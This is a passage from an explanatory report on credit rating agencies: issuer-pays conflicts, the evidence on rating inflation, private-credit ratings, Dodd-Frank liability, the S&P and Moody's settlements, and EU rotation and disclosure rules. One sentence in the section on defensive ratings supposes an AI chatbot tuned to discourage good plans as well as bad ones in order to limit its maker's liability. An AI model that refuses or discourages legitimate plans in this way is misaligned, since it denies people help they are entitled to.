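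Ratings still ranked bonds by risk. Ashcraft and colleagues found that deals with weaker loans generally had larger cushions, and that deals with larger cushions had more defaults, as you would expect if agencies required larger cushions for riskier deals. But an agency can put every bond in the right order and still rate them all two notches too high. That doesn't hurt investors who only want to choose the safer of two bonds, but it matters to a fund that may hold only investment-grade bonds, or an insurer that sets aside capital according to the grade, because they rely on the level of the rating.

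### When the payment itself changed

During the boom, issuers paid for nearly all ratings, so researchers could not compare the same agency's ratings with and without issuer fees. They can make that comparison in the corporate bond market of the 1970s, because S&P began charging issuers four years after Moody's did.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same bonds. While investors still paid S&P, its ratings were lower on average than Moody's. After S&P began charging issuers instead, its ratings rose by an average of about a fifth of a rating category, as if it had moved one bond in five up by a full category, and the difference disappeared. A recession or a new regulation doesn't easily explain the change, because either would have affected both agencies' ratings. The increase occurred only among bonds for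 which S&P could expect higher fees or whose issuers had lower credit quality, where the conflict of interest should be strongest.

Bonsall (2014), in *The Impact of Issuer-Pay on Corporate Bond Rating Properties*, offers a different interpretation. An issuer that hires an agency can share private budgets and plans with it. Good news in these documents would justifiably raise some ratings. Bonsall examined the switches at both agencies and found that ratings became more informative once issuers paid for them.

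Both studies can be right, because a rating may contain more information and still be a little too generous. The rise was concentrated among weaker issuers, but this doesn't favor either study, since outsiders probably know least about those issuers. The rise of a fifth of a category is therefore best treated as a rough upper limit on how much the fee inflated S&P's ratings in those years. That is small compared with the CDO figures, but corporate bonds are simpler, and a single company's fee gave it much less influence over an agency than a bank with dozens of deals a year would later have.

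Competition for issuers' business might have added to the pressure. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, studied Fitch's growth into a serious rival to Moody's and S&P. In industries where Fitch had a larger market share, Moody's and S&P's ratings were higher, predicted defaults less well, and corresponded less closely to bond yields.

The result depends on the industries being comparable in other respects. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings after accounting for unobserved differences between industries. Fitch may have been strongest in industries whose companies had high ratings anyway. The original finding also concerned competition among agencies that issuers already paid, so it could not have isolated the effect of issuers paying.

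The most direct evidence on whether payments affect ratings comes from India, where researchers could see what issuers paid agencies for services other than ratings. Baghai and Becker (2018), in *Non-Rating Revenue and Conflicts of Interest*, found that an agency rated issuers that bought these services from it higher than agencies without such contracts did. The difference grew with the amount the issuer paid.

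The agencies' consulting clients defaulted more often than other issuers with the same ratings, and that difference also grew with the amount paid. Bonsall's explanation might apply here too, since a consultant learns a great deal about a client, but if the agencies had learned good news, their clients should have defaulted no more often than the others. The direction of cause is still uncertain, because an issuer may prefer to give its consulting work to an agency that already thinks well of it. The study shows that an agency's judgment can become more biased as payments grow, but it covers fees paid on top of the rating fee, so its figures can't be applied to an agency that sells only ratings.

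### The dispute over private ratings

The newest evidence concerns private credit, loans that investment funds and other lenders make directly to companies. US life insurers have bought a lot of it, often with private ratings instead of published ones. According to Institutional Investor, the three big agencies rated roughly 1,000 private securities in both 2019 and 2023. Smaller, specialized agencies rated about 7,000 in 2023, several times their earlier number.

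State regulators set common standards for insurers through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which has its own staff of analysts. In a 2024 report, the NAIC compared its analysts' grades for 109 securities with the private ratings those securities later received. The private ratings were three notches higher on average. The DESK's *Rules & Ratings* reports that the gap was 3.01 notches at the smaller agencies and 1.9 at the larger ones, and that the private rating moved 17 of the securities from junk to investment grade.

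The NAIC's analysts are an attractive benchmark because they earn no fee from issuers. The 109 securities are an unusual sample, though, because insurers content with the NAIC's grade had little reason to seek a private rating. Those that sought one probably had the most to gain from a second opinion. The NAIC's staff may also have been too strict. Only data on later defaults could show which side was right, and the comparison did not include any. The NAIC withdrew the report after the industry protested, and CeFPro reports that the reasons were limited data and the risk of misinterpretation.

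The agencies then quarreled over the figures. Fitch used them in December 2024 to argue that not all private ratings were equally reliable. KBRA, one of the smaller agencies, replied that Fitch was relying on a retracted report to win business in a growing market. Both agencies had a commercial interest in the dispute. In October 2025 the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, warned that smaller agencies may face commercial pressure to give more favorable ratings (*BIS flags risk of inflated private loan credit ratings*, 2025), though this warning does not measure whether ratings were inflated.

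In June 2026, a study by researchers at Columbia Business School examined more than $4 trillion of assets, making it much larger than the NAIC's study of 109 securities. They concluded that private ratings systematically understate risk, according to Bloomberg's *Inflated ‘Private’ Ratings Mask Credit Risk, Columbia Study Says* (2026). If the gap between private and public ratings disappeared, insurers would need an extra $4.5 billion of capital a year, according to Traders Union's *U.S. insurers face scrutiny over private credit ratings use*.

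KBRA disputed this study too. Private Equity Wire quotes it as objecting that the capital figure is "a modelled sensitivity", not an observed shortfall. KBRA also pointed out that the strongest evidence came from speculative-grade securities, a small part of the market. That limits the finding's scope but doesn't refute it, and the rise in S&P's ratings that Jiang and colleagues found in the 1970s was also among weak credits.

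The fee's effect is especially hard to isolate in this market because the buyers want high ratings too. Capital rules give an insurer an interest in a flattering rating, which competes with its interest in an accurate one. The issuer and the investor may then both prefer a lenient agency, and an agency could face much the same pressure whichever of them paid.

Regulators have acted while the argument continues. The NAIC voted in August 2024 to let its staff challenge ratings they consider unreasonable, but the planned January 2026 start was delayed, according to KBRA's *Private Credit*. In September 2026 the NAIC defended its supervision of insurers' private credit in a reply to Senator Elizabeth Warren, according to Claims Journal's *Insurance Regulators Defend State-Led Model in Reply to Warren* (2026). It also moved that month to tighten its rules with new checks that focus partly on ratings,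 according to Rodriguez (2026) in *NAIC targets $1.2 trillion in insurer private credit with tighter solvency rules*.

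## What legal liability and penalties changed

In Bolton and colleagues' model, an agency loses only its future business if investors catch it inflating a rating. Damages and fines could add to that loss, which would make inflated ratings less profitable even in a boom. But for most of the issuer-pays era, US investors had little chance of winning damages.

### Two legal shields

Rating agencies argued in US courts that a rating is an opinion, like a newspaper editorial, and that the First Amendment protects it as free speech. Where a judge agreed, an investor had to prove that the agency knew the rating was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true, and proving carelessness was not enough. For example, if an analyst forgot to load a year of mortgage defaults into a model but sincerely believed the result, an investor could lose even after showing that no competent analyst would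 have made that mistake.

Proof of what analysts believed is usually in the agency's own emails, which investors generally can't demand until a judge has refused to dismiss the case. The agencies' free-speech defense kept most lawsuits from reaching trial, according to *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015). The defense was weaker when an agency showed a rating only to chosen investors instead of publishing it. Courts consider that difference, and they have become less willing to accept the defense, according to *Credit Rating Agencies: Regulation and Liability* (Colin Bradshaw, 2020), a law review article very critical of the agencies.

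The other legal protection concerned new securities. A company that sells securities to the US public usually has to file a registration statement describing them. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue the company over false statements in that document, as well as the accountants and other experts who agreed to let the company cite their work. The expert has to show that it investigated with reasonable care, and the buyers don't have to prove recklessness.

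SEC Rule 436(g) exempted registered rating agencies from this liability. Issuers could quote a rating without the agency's consent, and the agency did not count as an expert. In October 2009, the SEC's *Concept Release on Possible Rescission of Rule 436(g)* invited comments on ending the exemption. Defenders of the exemption argued that a default doesn't prove a rating was wrong, since even a well-founded high rating leaves some risk.

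### Dodd-Frank and the refusal of consent

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 weakened both protections. Section 933 lets an investor's securities fraud suit proceed if it alleges that the agency knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate the security reasonably or to obtain reasonable verification from someone else. This shifts the dispute from what the analysts believed to what they did, which is easier for an outsider to show.

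Recklessness is still hard to prove. Bradshaw argues that Congress should have chosen negligence (a failure to take reasonable care), and he points out that investors brought only a few private cases over their losses in the financial crisis. But the agencies issued the ratings behind those losses before the Act, so the small number of cases is a poor test of the new standard.

Section 939G ended the rating agencies' exemption from expert liability. From July 22, 2010, an issuer needed an agency's consent to cite the agency's rating in a registration statement, and an agency that consented could be liable as an expert. S&P, Moody's, Fitch and DBRS withdrew their ratings from the offering documents, according to American Banker's *Ford Pushes Through with Offering Despite Problems in ABS Market*.

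Ordinary corporate issuers could leave the rating out of their offering documents, but SEC rules required issuers of asset-backed securities, which are built on car loans, mortgages and similar debts, to disclose any rating on which the sale depended. Without the agencies' consent, these issuers could neither cite the rating nor omit it. Ford's finance company reportedly pulled a $1.08 billion sale of securities backed by car loans. New issues in this market froze, according to Treasury & Risk's *Raters Strike Before Ink Is Dry* (2010).

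The SEC backed down almost immediately. On July 22, Meredith Cross (2010) announced in *Statement Regarding the Registered Asset-Backed Securities Market* that the division she headed would let issuers omit the ratings for six months, and Ford went ahead with its sale. The agencies were still refusing consent in November, and SEC staff extended the relief "pending further notice" in a letter to Ford, *Regulation AB Item 1120* (2010), explaining that registered sales could not continue without it. The relief was still in effect in January 2022, when ten organizations and individuals signed Americans for Financial Reform's *Letter Calling on the SEC to Rescind the 2010 Ford Motor Credit* (2022).

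Even an honest agency might refuse to accept liability for its ratings unless it could charge far more. By Jeon and Lovo's figures, an agency earns up to $100,000 for rating a $200 million bond. If the bond defaulted and investors lost half their money, damages could reach $100 million, or a thousand such fees. An agency that lost one such case for every thousand bonds it rated would pay out everything it earned from them. Bradshaw is therefore too quick to see the refusal as an implicit admission that the agencies sell access to regulated investors instead of valuable information, on the grounds that a firm confident in its ratings should not fear liability.

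The agencies could refuse because issuers could not sell their securities without ratings. The agencies had made a similar threat in 1977 in response to a comparable proposal. Nobody knows whether they would have given in if the SEC had held out. Their refusal left investors slightly worse informed than before, because issuers of asset-backed securities could now omit ratings from their offering documents while still relying on them to make the sale.

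### What S&P and Moody's paid

Federal and state governments had more success against the rating agencies than most private investors did. The Justice Department sued S&P in 2013 over its ratings of mortgage securities and CDOs, and S&P settled two years later. Moody's settled for $863.8 million in 2017, before the department had sued (D.C. Office of the Attorney General, *Attorney General Racine Announces $863.8 Million Multistate Settlement with Moody’s*, 2017).

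| | S&P, February 2015 | Moody's, January 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Total payment | $1.375 billion | $863.8 million |
| Federal penalty | $687.5 million | $437.5 million |
| Recipients of the rest | 19 states and Washington, D.C. | 21 states and Washington, D.C. |
| Promises about future conduct | obey state consumer protection laws and answer the states' requests for information | keep sales staff out of ratings, review changes of method independently and stop tying certain employees' pay to company profits |

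Moody's chief executive also had to certify compliance for at least five years.

The statements of facts that both companies accepted matter for the dispute over motive because they don't depend on a researcher's inference. S&P acknowledged that it had timed updates to its CDO model partly by how they would affect its business with issuers. In July 2005, a manager reported that S&P had "toned down and slowed down" the release of a new version, according to the Justice Department's *Statement of Facts*. One investment bank had commented that S&P would lose business because of the new version.

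Moody's acknowledged that in 2004 it began rating some CDO securities Aaa by a more lenient standard than the one it had published. It extended the practice to all Aaa CDO securities in 2005 and to all Aaa structured securities in 2006. Many of the banks and issuers knew, but Moody's never told the wider market. Griffin and Tang had found much the same practice in the files of the agency they did not name.

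Neither company admitted breaking the law. PBS reported that S&P did not have to admit wrongdoing, and Moody's (2017) told investors that the agreement contained "no finding of any violation of law".

The payments were large, but S&P paid about eight years after the last of the conduct and Moody's about ten, by which time many of the people responsible could have left. At its early 2024 pace, Moody's would take in rating revenue equal to its settlement in under three months. Together the two companies paid $2.2 billion, which is less than one percent of the $250 billion that financial institutions have paid since 2009 in litigation related to the same securities, according to an estimate cited by Americans for Financial Reform. Banks would be expected to owe more, since they created and sold the securities.

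### Whether the settlements stopped the favors

New private mortgage securities and CDOs almost disappeared after the crisis, so researchers could not easily test whether the settlements improved the ratings of these products. Herpfer and Maturana studied company loans instead in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (2025). Some loan contracts raise the interest rate when the borrower's credit rating falls, and about $900 billion of loans tie interest to ratings alone.

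In February 2005 the Walt Disney Company arranged a credit line of this kind for $2.25 billion. Disney would pay 13 basis points above a benchmark rate if its rating was A-plus or A, and 14 if it was A-minus. A one-notch downgrade from A-plus to A would have cost Disney nothing, but another notch down to A-minus would have cost it up to $225,000 a year. An agency that wanted to please Disney therefore had more reason to avoid the second downgrade than the first.

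Herpfer and Maturana's sample contains 1,988 loans to 510 companies between 2000 and 2016. On average, S&P or Moody's downgraded 2.57 percent of borrowers in a given quarter. When the extra interest a downgrade would trigger was one standard deviation higher (about 12 basis points), the quarterly chance of a downgrade was 0.67 percentage points, or 26 percent, lower. Over a year, that would lower the chance from about 10 percent to about 7 percent. Downgrades also came about 155 days later when the extra interest was higher by the same amount.

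Companies that expect to do well might agree to steeper interest increases if downgraded. To test whether this explained the effect, Herpfer and Maturana compared each loan only with itself at different times, after the borrower had agreed to the terms. The effect grew to 1.43 percentage points. Companies facing costlier downgrades also did not perform better afterwards.

These companies probably didn't produce the effect by hiding bad news from the agencies, because it persisted among companies hurt by a steep fall in commodity prices, which no analyst could have missed. The effect was absent for loans that tied interest to accounting ratios, where a downgrade would not directly raise the client's interest, and it was stronger when the agency's own rating determined the interest rate. Herpfer and Maturana concede that each result alone could have another explanation, but it's hard to think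 of one that fits them all.

Banks seem to have known about the problem. The spread they charged over the benchmark rate was about 6 percent higher when the average cost of a downgrade was one standard deviation higher. Investors who later bought such loans apparently demanded less compensation for this risk, though that finding rests on only 75 loans.

If S&P's settlement had made the agencies less willing to do favors, the cost of a downgrade should have influenced their ratings less from the second quarter of 2015. Herpfer and Maturana found no significant weakening of that influence. They also found none after 2008, when the agencies might already have feared lawsuits. The data end in December 2016, so they cover only seven quarters after S&P settled and can't show whether Moody's later promises worked. S&P's settlement also concerned its ratings of structured securities, not company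 loans. The results are evidence against a broad change of habits soon after a record penalty, but a narrower or slower improvement is still possible.

### Lower ratings and false warnings

Dodd-Frank's liability provisions applied to company ratings too. Dimitrov and colleagues compared corporate bond ratings issued from 2006 until the Act passed in July 2010 with those issued from then until May 2012. Ratings should have become more accurate and informative if the threat of liability had made the agencies more careful, but lower and less informative if it had only made them more defensive.

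The evidence favored the defensive explanation. With other factors held constant, the odds that a bond was rated junk were 1.19 times as high after Dodd-Frank as before. If 20 out of every 100 bonds had been rated junk before, about 23 would be afterwards. The odds of a false warning, meaning a junk rating on a bond that did not default within a year, were 1.84 times as high.

Investors also reacted less to downgrades after the Act. The average fall in a bond's price following a downgrade shrank from 1.02 to 0.65 percent, and the average fall in share prices shrank from 2.46 to 1.25 percent. Bond prices responded to upgrades much as before.

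An agency may rate a bond lower than it thinks is accurate because the penalties are one-sided. Investors may sue if a highly rated bond defaults, but they have little reason to sue if a junk bond pays in full. Suppose an agency must label each bond investment grade or junk. It loses 10 units if a bond it called investment grade defaults, and 1 unit, in annoyed clients and lost fees, if a bond it called junk pays in full. The agency then minimizes its expected loss by calling a bond junk whenever the chance of default is above one in eleven, or about 9 percent.

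If higher damages raise the loss from a missed default to 30, the threshold falls to one in 31, or about 3 percent. The agency now labels every bond with a default risk between 3 and 9 percent as junk, although its analysts have learned nothing new about them. Investors learn less from a junk rating because it now covers many fairly safe bonds.

Heavier penalties for one kind of error can therefore produce more errors of the opposite kind. An AI company that paid damages only when its chatbot encouraged bad plans could likewise protect itself by making the chatbot discourage good plans as well as bad ones.

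A modest penalty might still be useful. If issuers' fees push ratings up, the risk of paying damages could push them down and bring the average rating closer to the truth. But the penalty would not help the agency tell good bonds from bad ones unless it also led analysts to investigate more thoroughly.

It is unclear how much of this defensive behavior Dodd-Frank caused. Most junk bonds survive any given year, so the measure of false warnings partly reflects how many bonds are rated junk. It also tends to rise in a recovery, when defaults are rare. Dimitrov and colleagues controlled for economic conditions and found similar results, but their data ended less than two years after the Act, before regulators had written many of the detailed rules.

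Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam (2022), in *Regulation, asset complexity, and the informativeness of credit ratings*, found that the Act's effect depended on how complex the rated asset was. The 2018 version of their study, *The Rules of the Rating Game*, covers 4,332 corporate bond downgrades between 2003 and 2014. It treats bonds from banks and other financial companies as harder to judge because these companies face many kinds of risk and often have complicated structures.

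| Average fall in a bond's price around a downgrade | Before the financial crisis | After Dodd-Frank |
|---|---|---|
| Non-financial companies | 0.70% | 1.10% |
| Financial companies | 0.45% | 0.24% |

Downgrades became more informative for simpler companies and less informative for complex ones. A legal threat may lead an agency to investigate when the facts are fairly easy to find, but to rate cautiously instead when they are not.

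Dimitrov and colleagues had also studied non-financial companies, so the two teams reached different conclusions about much the same bonds. This may be partly because they chose different starting points. Jankowitsch and colleagues compared ratings after Dodd-Frank with those from before the crisis, while Dimitrov and colleagues' earlier period included the crisis, when prices reacted most strongly to downgrades. A return to calmer markets would make downgrades look less informative in Dimitrov and colleagues' comparison, even if the agencies had not changed. Neither study can fully separate the effect of the threat of lawsuits from that of other changes after the crisis, such as the removal of ratings from federal rules.

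Jankowitsch and colleagues nevertheless found some sign that the agencies had become defensive. After Dodd-Frank, investors anticipated upgrades more often, which suggests the agencies had become slower to grant them. They link this reluctance to the greater risk of lawsuits over ratings that are too high.

Herpfer and Maturana's finding that agencies kept favoring some clients is compatible with the evidence of defensive ratings, because liability could lower ratings on average without removing the bias among clients. For example, an agency could lower all its ratings by half a notch and still spare the clients that had the most to lose from a downgrade. Herpfer and Maturana's method removes changes that affect all borrowers in the same quarter, so it would not detect a general shift toward caution.

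### Liability for careless work in Australia and Europe

A court can reduce the pressure for defensive ratings by asking whether the agency did competent work, not just whether the bond defaulted. The Federal Court of Australia took this approach in *Bathurst Regional Council v Local Government Financial Services* (2012). The case concerned a security that the bank ABN AMRO designed and S&P rated AAA in 2006. It used leverage to magnify bets on companies' creditworthiness. Local councils in New South Wales bought it and lost most of the money they invested.

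Justice Jayne Jagot ruled that no reasonably competent agency could have given the security a AAA rating. S&P had accepted the bank's figure for a crucial input, the volatility of credit prices, instead of calculating its own. She held that S&P owed the councils a duty of care even though they had never paid the agency, and she made S&P share liability for their losses with the bank and the firm that sold them the security. An appeal court upheld the ruling in 2014. The case shows that investors can win when they only have to prove negligence, but the security was extreme and S&P's error was unusually plain.

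The European Union added a right to damages to its credit rating regulation in 2013. Under article 35a, an investor can claim damages if the agency broke one of the regulation's listed rules intentionally or through gross negligence, the breach affected the rating, and the investor relied on the rating with due care. These conditions protect an agency that made an honest mistake, but they are hard to satisfy because the investor must give detailed evidence of the breach and its effect on the rating, usually without access to the agency's files. National law defines gross negligence, so the outcome may also depend on the country.

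Article 35a also lets issuers sue, unless they caused the breach by supplying misleading information. An issuer would normally complain that its rating was too low, so an agency can be liable for ratings that are too low as well as too high. That should make defensively low ratings less attractive, but it also gives the company that pays for the rating another way to press for a higher one.

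## What rotation, second ratings and disclosure changed

Liability makes a bad rating more costly for the agency. European lawmakers also tried to reduce the reward for pleasing a client by limiting how long an agency could work for the same one.

### Ending the stream of fees

Suppose a bank sells one structured deal a year and pays an agency $100,000 to rate each one. An agency that expects to keep the bank for ten years could lose $1 million by giving the first deal a lower rating than the bank wants. If the law makes the agency leave after four years, it could lose $400,000 over the first deal and only $100,000 over the last. Its reputation with other clients and investors is worth as much as before, so the agency gains less by inflating a rating but would lose nearly as much if it were caught.

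The European Parliament and Council gave two further reasons for mandatory rotation in *Regulation (EU) No 462/2013* (2013). Long relationships can make analysts too sympathetic to a client. Issuers also hesitate to change agencies because investors may take the change as a sign of trouble, but a change that every issuer has to make doesn't suggest trouble.

But under rotation, the issuer still chooses a new agency each time a contract ends, and can look for a lenient one. An agency that hopes to return after its break also still has some reason to please the issuer.

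### A broad proposal and a narrow law

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011) would have applied rotation to almost every rating that issuers pay for. As enacted, article 6b of the EU's credit rating regulation applies it only to re-securitizations, which are structured securities built from slices of other structured securities. Many of the CDOs that failed in the crisis were re-securitizations.

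| | Proposal of 2011 | Law from June 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings covered | all that issuers pay for, except ratings of governments | new re-securitizations |
| Longest engagement | three years, or until the tenth bond if that came sooner, but at least one year | four years |
| Issuers with several agencies | only one agency had to meet this limit; the others could stay six years | exempt if at least four agencies each rate more than 10 percent of the deals |
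| Break before returning | four years | as long as the expired contract, up to four years |
| Outgoing agency hands over a file | yes | no |

Under the proposal, a bank that sold a dozen deals a year might have had to replace an agency every twelve months.

The four-year limit in the final law applies to deals whose underlying assets come from the same originator, roughly the firm that made the loans. Each deal's issuer is a newly created vehicle, so a limit tied to the issuer would never have taken effect. The 10 percent test likewise counts the originator's outstanding rated re-securitizations.

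The law also exempts any agency with fewer than 50 employees in its rating business or less than €10 million in annual rating revenue, because a new agency would struggle to grow if it had to give up its clients. An outgoing agency may keep monitoring the deals it has already rated, for a fee, until they end. It may also rate the originator's new deals if nobody hires it to.

The lawmakers limited the rotation rule to re-securitizations because they feared its side effects. Rating a new borrower costs more than monitoring a familiar one, and a new agency may know less about the borrower. They expected rotation to lose little knowledge in re-securitizations, where each deal is different anyway. These securities had also performed worst in the crisis.

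### Who objected

The think tank cep conceded in *Credit Rating Agencies (Regulation)* (2014) that the proposed rotation would make agencies more independent, but argued that it would also distort competition and lower the quality of ratings.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which supervises rating agencies in the EU, asked the industry for its views in early 2015. ESMA's *Competition, choice and conflicts of interest in the credit rating industry* (2015) analyzes the 62 responses. Thirty respondents opposed extending rotation to other kinds of debt. Only two small agencies, which stood to gain clients, and one issuer supported it.

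Issuers and large agencies had obvious reasons to object. Six investors or investor associations also opposed the extension, and none supported it. Their opposition is more informative because rotation was supposed to protect investors. But some investors also benefit from generous ratings, as the dispute over insurers' private ratings suggests.

Some opponents of agency rotation doubted that long relationships made agencies less independent, or thought that rotating analysts within an agency was enough. Others complained about the time and money needed to teach a new agency about a complicated bank. Some expected prices to rise and agencies to have less reason to build a good record, since even an excellent agency would have to leave.

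The continuity objection is the most persuasive for ordinary company bonds. Agencies use different methods, so a company's rating could change when it switched agencies, even if its finances had not changed. If the bonds fell below investment grade, some funds would have to sell them. ESMA pointed out that this risk is smaller under the actual law, which lets the old agency keep monitoring its existing ratings.

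A handover file might have helped the new agency, but most respondents who discussed the idea disliked it. An agency that starts from its predecessor's analysis may find it hard to justify a different conclusion, and rotation is largely meant to produce a fresh judgment.

### A rule without a test

By July 2015, no registered agency had rated a new re-securitization in the EU since the rotation rule took effect. The market had never recovered from the financial crisis, so the rule had never forced anyone to change agencies. ESMA acknowledged that lawmakers had chosen a poor market for testing rotation.

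It also doubted that the rule could work if the market revived. Only four agencies had ever rated re-securitizations in the EU, and a separate rule required two ratings for each deal. An issuer that used two agencies would have to hire the other two after four years, and an issuer that used three would have only one left. Without a choice, the issuer couldn't shop for a lenient agency, but the remaining agencies could charge more.

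The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2016) confirmed that nobody had yet applied the rotation rule and called extending it "premature". Since 2019, a separate EU law has banned most new re-securitizations, so the rule now applies to very little.

Europe's experiment therefore provides no evidence on whether rotation makes ratings more accurate, and there is little indirect evidence. The Commission's case for rotation drew on He and colleagues' finding that large issuers got better ratings, but that finding is about an issuer's size, not how long it had worked with an agency. *The Impact of Regulatory Changes on Rating Shopping and Rating Catering Behavior* (Karimov, Kara and colleagues, 2025) cites two more relevant studies. In one, issuers that regularly sold structured securities received more favorable ratings. In the other,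 frequent issuers tended to return to agencies that had rated them higher. Both results suggest that repeat business matters, but neither shows what would happen if the law interrupted it.

The EU had already required a milder remedy in 2009, the rotation of individual analysts. Lawmakers later judged it insufficient because a new analyst works for the same company, which still wants the client's fees. In 2016 the Commission wrote that rotating analysts could ensure independence and noted its cost, but gave no data on whether ratings had improved.

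Company auditors are another possible model. Three of ESMA's respondents cited the EU's new rotation periods for auditors when they asked for a limit of six to eight years instead of four. The comparison is imperfect because auditors apply common accounting standards, while each rating agency has its own methods. Changing auditors should therefore affect a company's accounts less than changing agencies affects its rating.

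### Two ratings for each structured security

The 2013 regulation also requires an issuer that wants a structured security rated to hire at least two agencies that are independent of each other. This should limit rating shopping but not end it.

The earlier example of agencies whose errors have a standard deviation of one notch shows how much difference the rule could make:

| Agencies asked | Average inflation if the issuer publishes the best rating | Average inflation if it publishes the best two |
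|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.56 notches | none |
| Three | 0.85 notches | 0.42 notches |
| Four | 1.03 notches | 0.66 notches |

The rule removes the bias only if the issuer asks exactly two agencies. It does nothing about catering, since both agencies may adjust their judgments to please the same client.

The rule requiring two ratings changed little at first, because most structured securities already had two, which the European Central Bank required before it would accept them as collateral. Only one issuer told ESMA that it had bought an extra rating because of the rule, for about €70,000. No investor who responded wanted a compulsory number of ratings, and some feared that such a requirement would encourage people to rely on ratings even more.

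The European Commission was more positive in 2016, because more agencies had begun rating structured securities. That is evidence of wider choice, but wider choice can also make it easier for issuers to shop for favorable ratings.

### Publishing ratings, methods and data

As the Commission observed, a second rating can influence the market only if investors know about it. The 2013 regulation requires agencies to disclose every rating they issue and to explain why they discontinue one. They must also send their ratings to ESMA for a free public website. The website leaves out ratings that agencies sell only to investors, because publishing them would destroy that business. The website was not fully working by October 2016.

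These duties do not cover a shadow rating that the issuer rejects before it becomes final. For structured securities, the EU already required agencies to disclose the deals that issuers had submitted for a first review or a preliminary rating. Investors can then learn that an agency saw a deal and did not rate it, though they may not learn what grade the agency was considering.

The regulation also covers rating methods. An agency that plans an important change to its methods must publish the proposal and its reasons, and invite comments for a month. If it finds an error that affects its ratings, it must also publish the error. Under these rules, Moody's could not lawfully have hidden its looser Aaa standard from the wider market. But ESMA, like the SEC, has no power to decide whether a method is good.

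Another way to expose an inflated rating is to let rival agencies check it. Since 2010, SEC rules have in effect required banks that sell structured securities in the United States to give other registered agencies the same data they give the agency they hire. The EU planned to go further by publishing data on the underlying loans on a public website, but in 2016 the Commission expected ESMA to miss the January 2017 deadline for setting it up.

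Access to data makes checking cheaper, but a rival still has to pay its analysts. If it publishes an unrequested rating, it earns no fee from the issuer, and investors can read the rating for free. The same problem helped end the investor-pays model. A small agency may still publish such ratings to build a reputation, and the Commission considered them an effective way to do so.

### Keeping analysts away from sales

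EU and US regulators also tried to shield analysts from commercial pressure. The EU forbids agencies to tie analysts' pay or performance reviews to revenue from the clients they rate, and it requires internal controls that keep rating teams independent of sales staff. In 2014 the SEC adopted a rule that bars an agency from issuing a rating if anyone who helps determine it also takes part in sales or is influenced by sales considerations.

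Such rules address the behavior in the S&P emails, where staff discussed rating criteria alongside lost deals. They don't change the agency's own financial interest. Its managers still know which clients bring in the most money and still choose who runs the rating department and how many analysts it has.

The SEC's rule took effect in mid-2015, shortly after S&P's settlement. Herpfer and Maturana found that agencies kept sparing clients from costly downgrades after the settlement, which is also weak evidence that the rule had no quick effect.

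### What European bond prices show

Karimov and colleagues tested whether investors still worried about shopping and catering after the European reforms. They studied 12,469 slices of structured securities from seven countries, issued between 1998 and 2018. They compared the years before 2008 with those after 2013 and left out the period between, when the crisis distorted prices and the reforms were incomplete.

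Like He and colleagues, they looked for investors' suspicion in the yield spreads on newly sold securities. Fear of shopping should raise the spread on a security with few ratings, and fear of catering should raise it on one whose ratings agree. The comparisons hold the rating and other features of the security constant:

| Difference in yield spread | 1998–2007 | 2014–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more ratings, compared with one | 19% lower | no significant difference |
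| Three ratings, compared with two | 22% lower | 26% lower |
| Ratings that agree, compared with ratings that differ | 19% higher | no significant difference |

The sign of catering disappeared, but one sign of shopping remained. Investors still paid more for securities with a third rating, perhaps because an issuer that showed only two might have hidden another. AAA securities with a single rating also continued to pay higher spreads.

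The catering result is the less certain of the two. Agreement is a rough measure of catering, since two honest agencies will often agree about a simple security. When Karimov and colleagues instead matched each security with a similar one, ratings that agreed added 9 basis points before 2008 and 8 after 2013. Neither figure was statistically significant, so that test gives no clear evidence of catering before 2008, and therefore none that it later declined.

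In the matched comparison, the third rating also lowered spreads in both periods. But the same method implies that after 2013, securities with two ratings paid 139 basis points more than those with one. That is hard to believe, because the main analysis finds almost no difference.

About a fifth of the securities sold after 2013 appear to have had only one rating, despite the new rule. Karimov and colleagues attribute this to uneven enforcement by national authorities. But their data include only S&P, Moody's and Fitch, so a security that Fitch and DBRS both rated would count as having one rating.

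Even if the change in prices was real, the reforms may not have caused it. Karimov and colleagues concede that the crisis alone could have made issuers more conservative and investors more careful. They also cite a study of 622 slices of US CDOs that found a similar pattern, with less catering after the crisis but continued shopping. The United States had its own reforms but no two-rating rule, so that rule is unlikely to be the main reason prices showed less evidence of catering.

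## Changing who pays the agency or who chooses it

Under rotation, second ratings and disclosure, issuers still pay the agencies and, except when a rule forces a change, choose them. Paying and choosing can be separated, as when a restaurant pays for a hygiene inspection but has to accept whichever inspector the city sends. Reformers have proposed changing who pays for ratings, who chooses the agency, or both.

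### What investors get for their money

The argument for having investors pay for ratings is that they lose money if they buy a bond whose rating was too high, so they have a reason to pay for accuracy. A few agencies kept selling ratings to subscribers after the large ones switched to charging issuers, so researchers can compare the two arrangements.

Günter Strobl and Han Xia compared the ratings that S&P and Egan-Jones, then an investor-paid agency, gave the same companies. S&P's ratings were higher, and the gap was wider where S&P had more business at stake. Jess and Kimberly Cornaggia (2013) compared Moody's with Rapid Ratings, another agency that issuers don't pay. Rapid Ratings warned of defaults earlier, but its ratings changed more often.

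*Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) cites a study in which Egan-Jones reacted faster than Moody's to changing conditions and responded more evenly to good and bad news. In Fazeli's own data, from 2013 to 2015, Egan-Jones updated a rating every 83 days on average and Moody's every 241 days. Faster updates can hurt some investors, because a fund that must sell a bond after a downgrade may sell it and then learn three months later that the downgrade was a mistake.

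An investor-paid agency may also improve its rivals' ratings. Xia (2014) found that S&P's ratings followed credit risk more closely once Egan-Jones began covering the same company, perhaps because S&P's errors became easier to spot. Becker and Milbourn found the opposite when Fitch, which issuers pay, took market share from S&P and Moody's.

The investor-pays model still has the free-rider problem that helped end it in the 1970s. Suppose an analysis costs $50,000 and would be worth $1,000 to each of 100 investors. It is worth doing because its total value is $100,000, but if 60 of the investors can learn the result from someone else without paying, the agency can collect at most $40,000 and won't do it.

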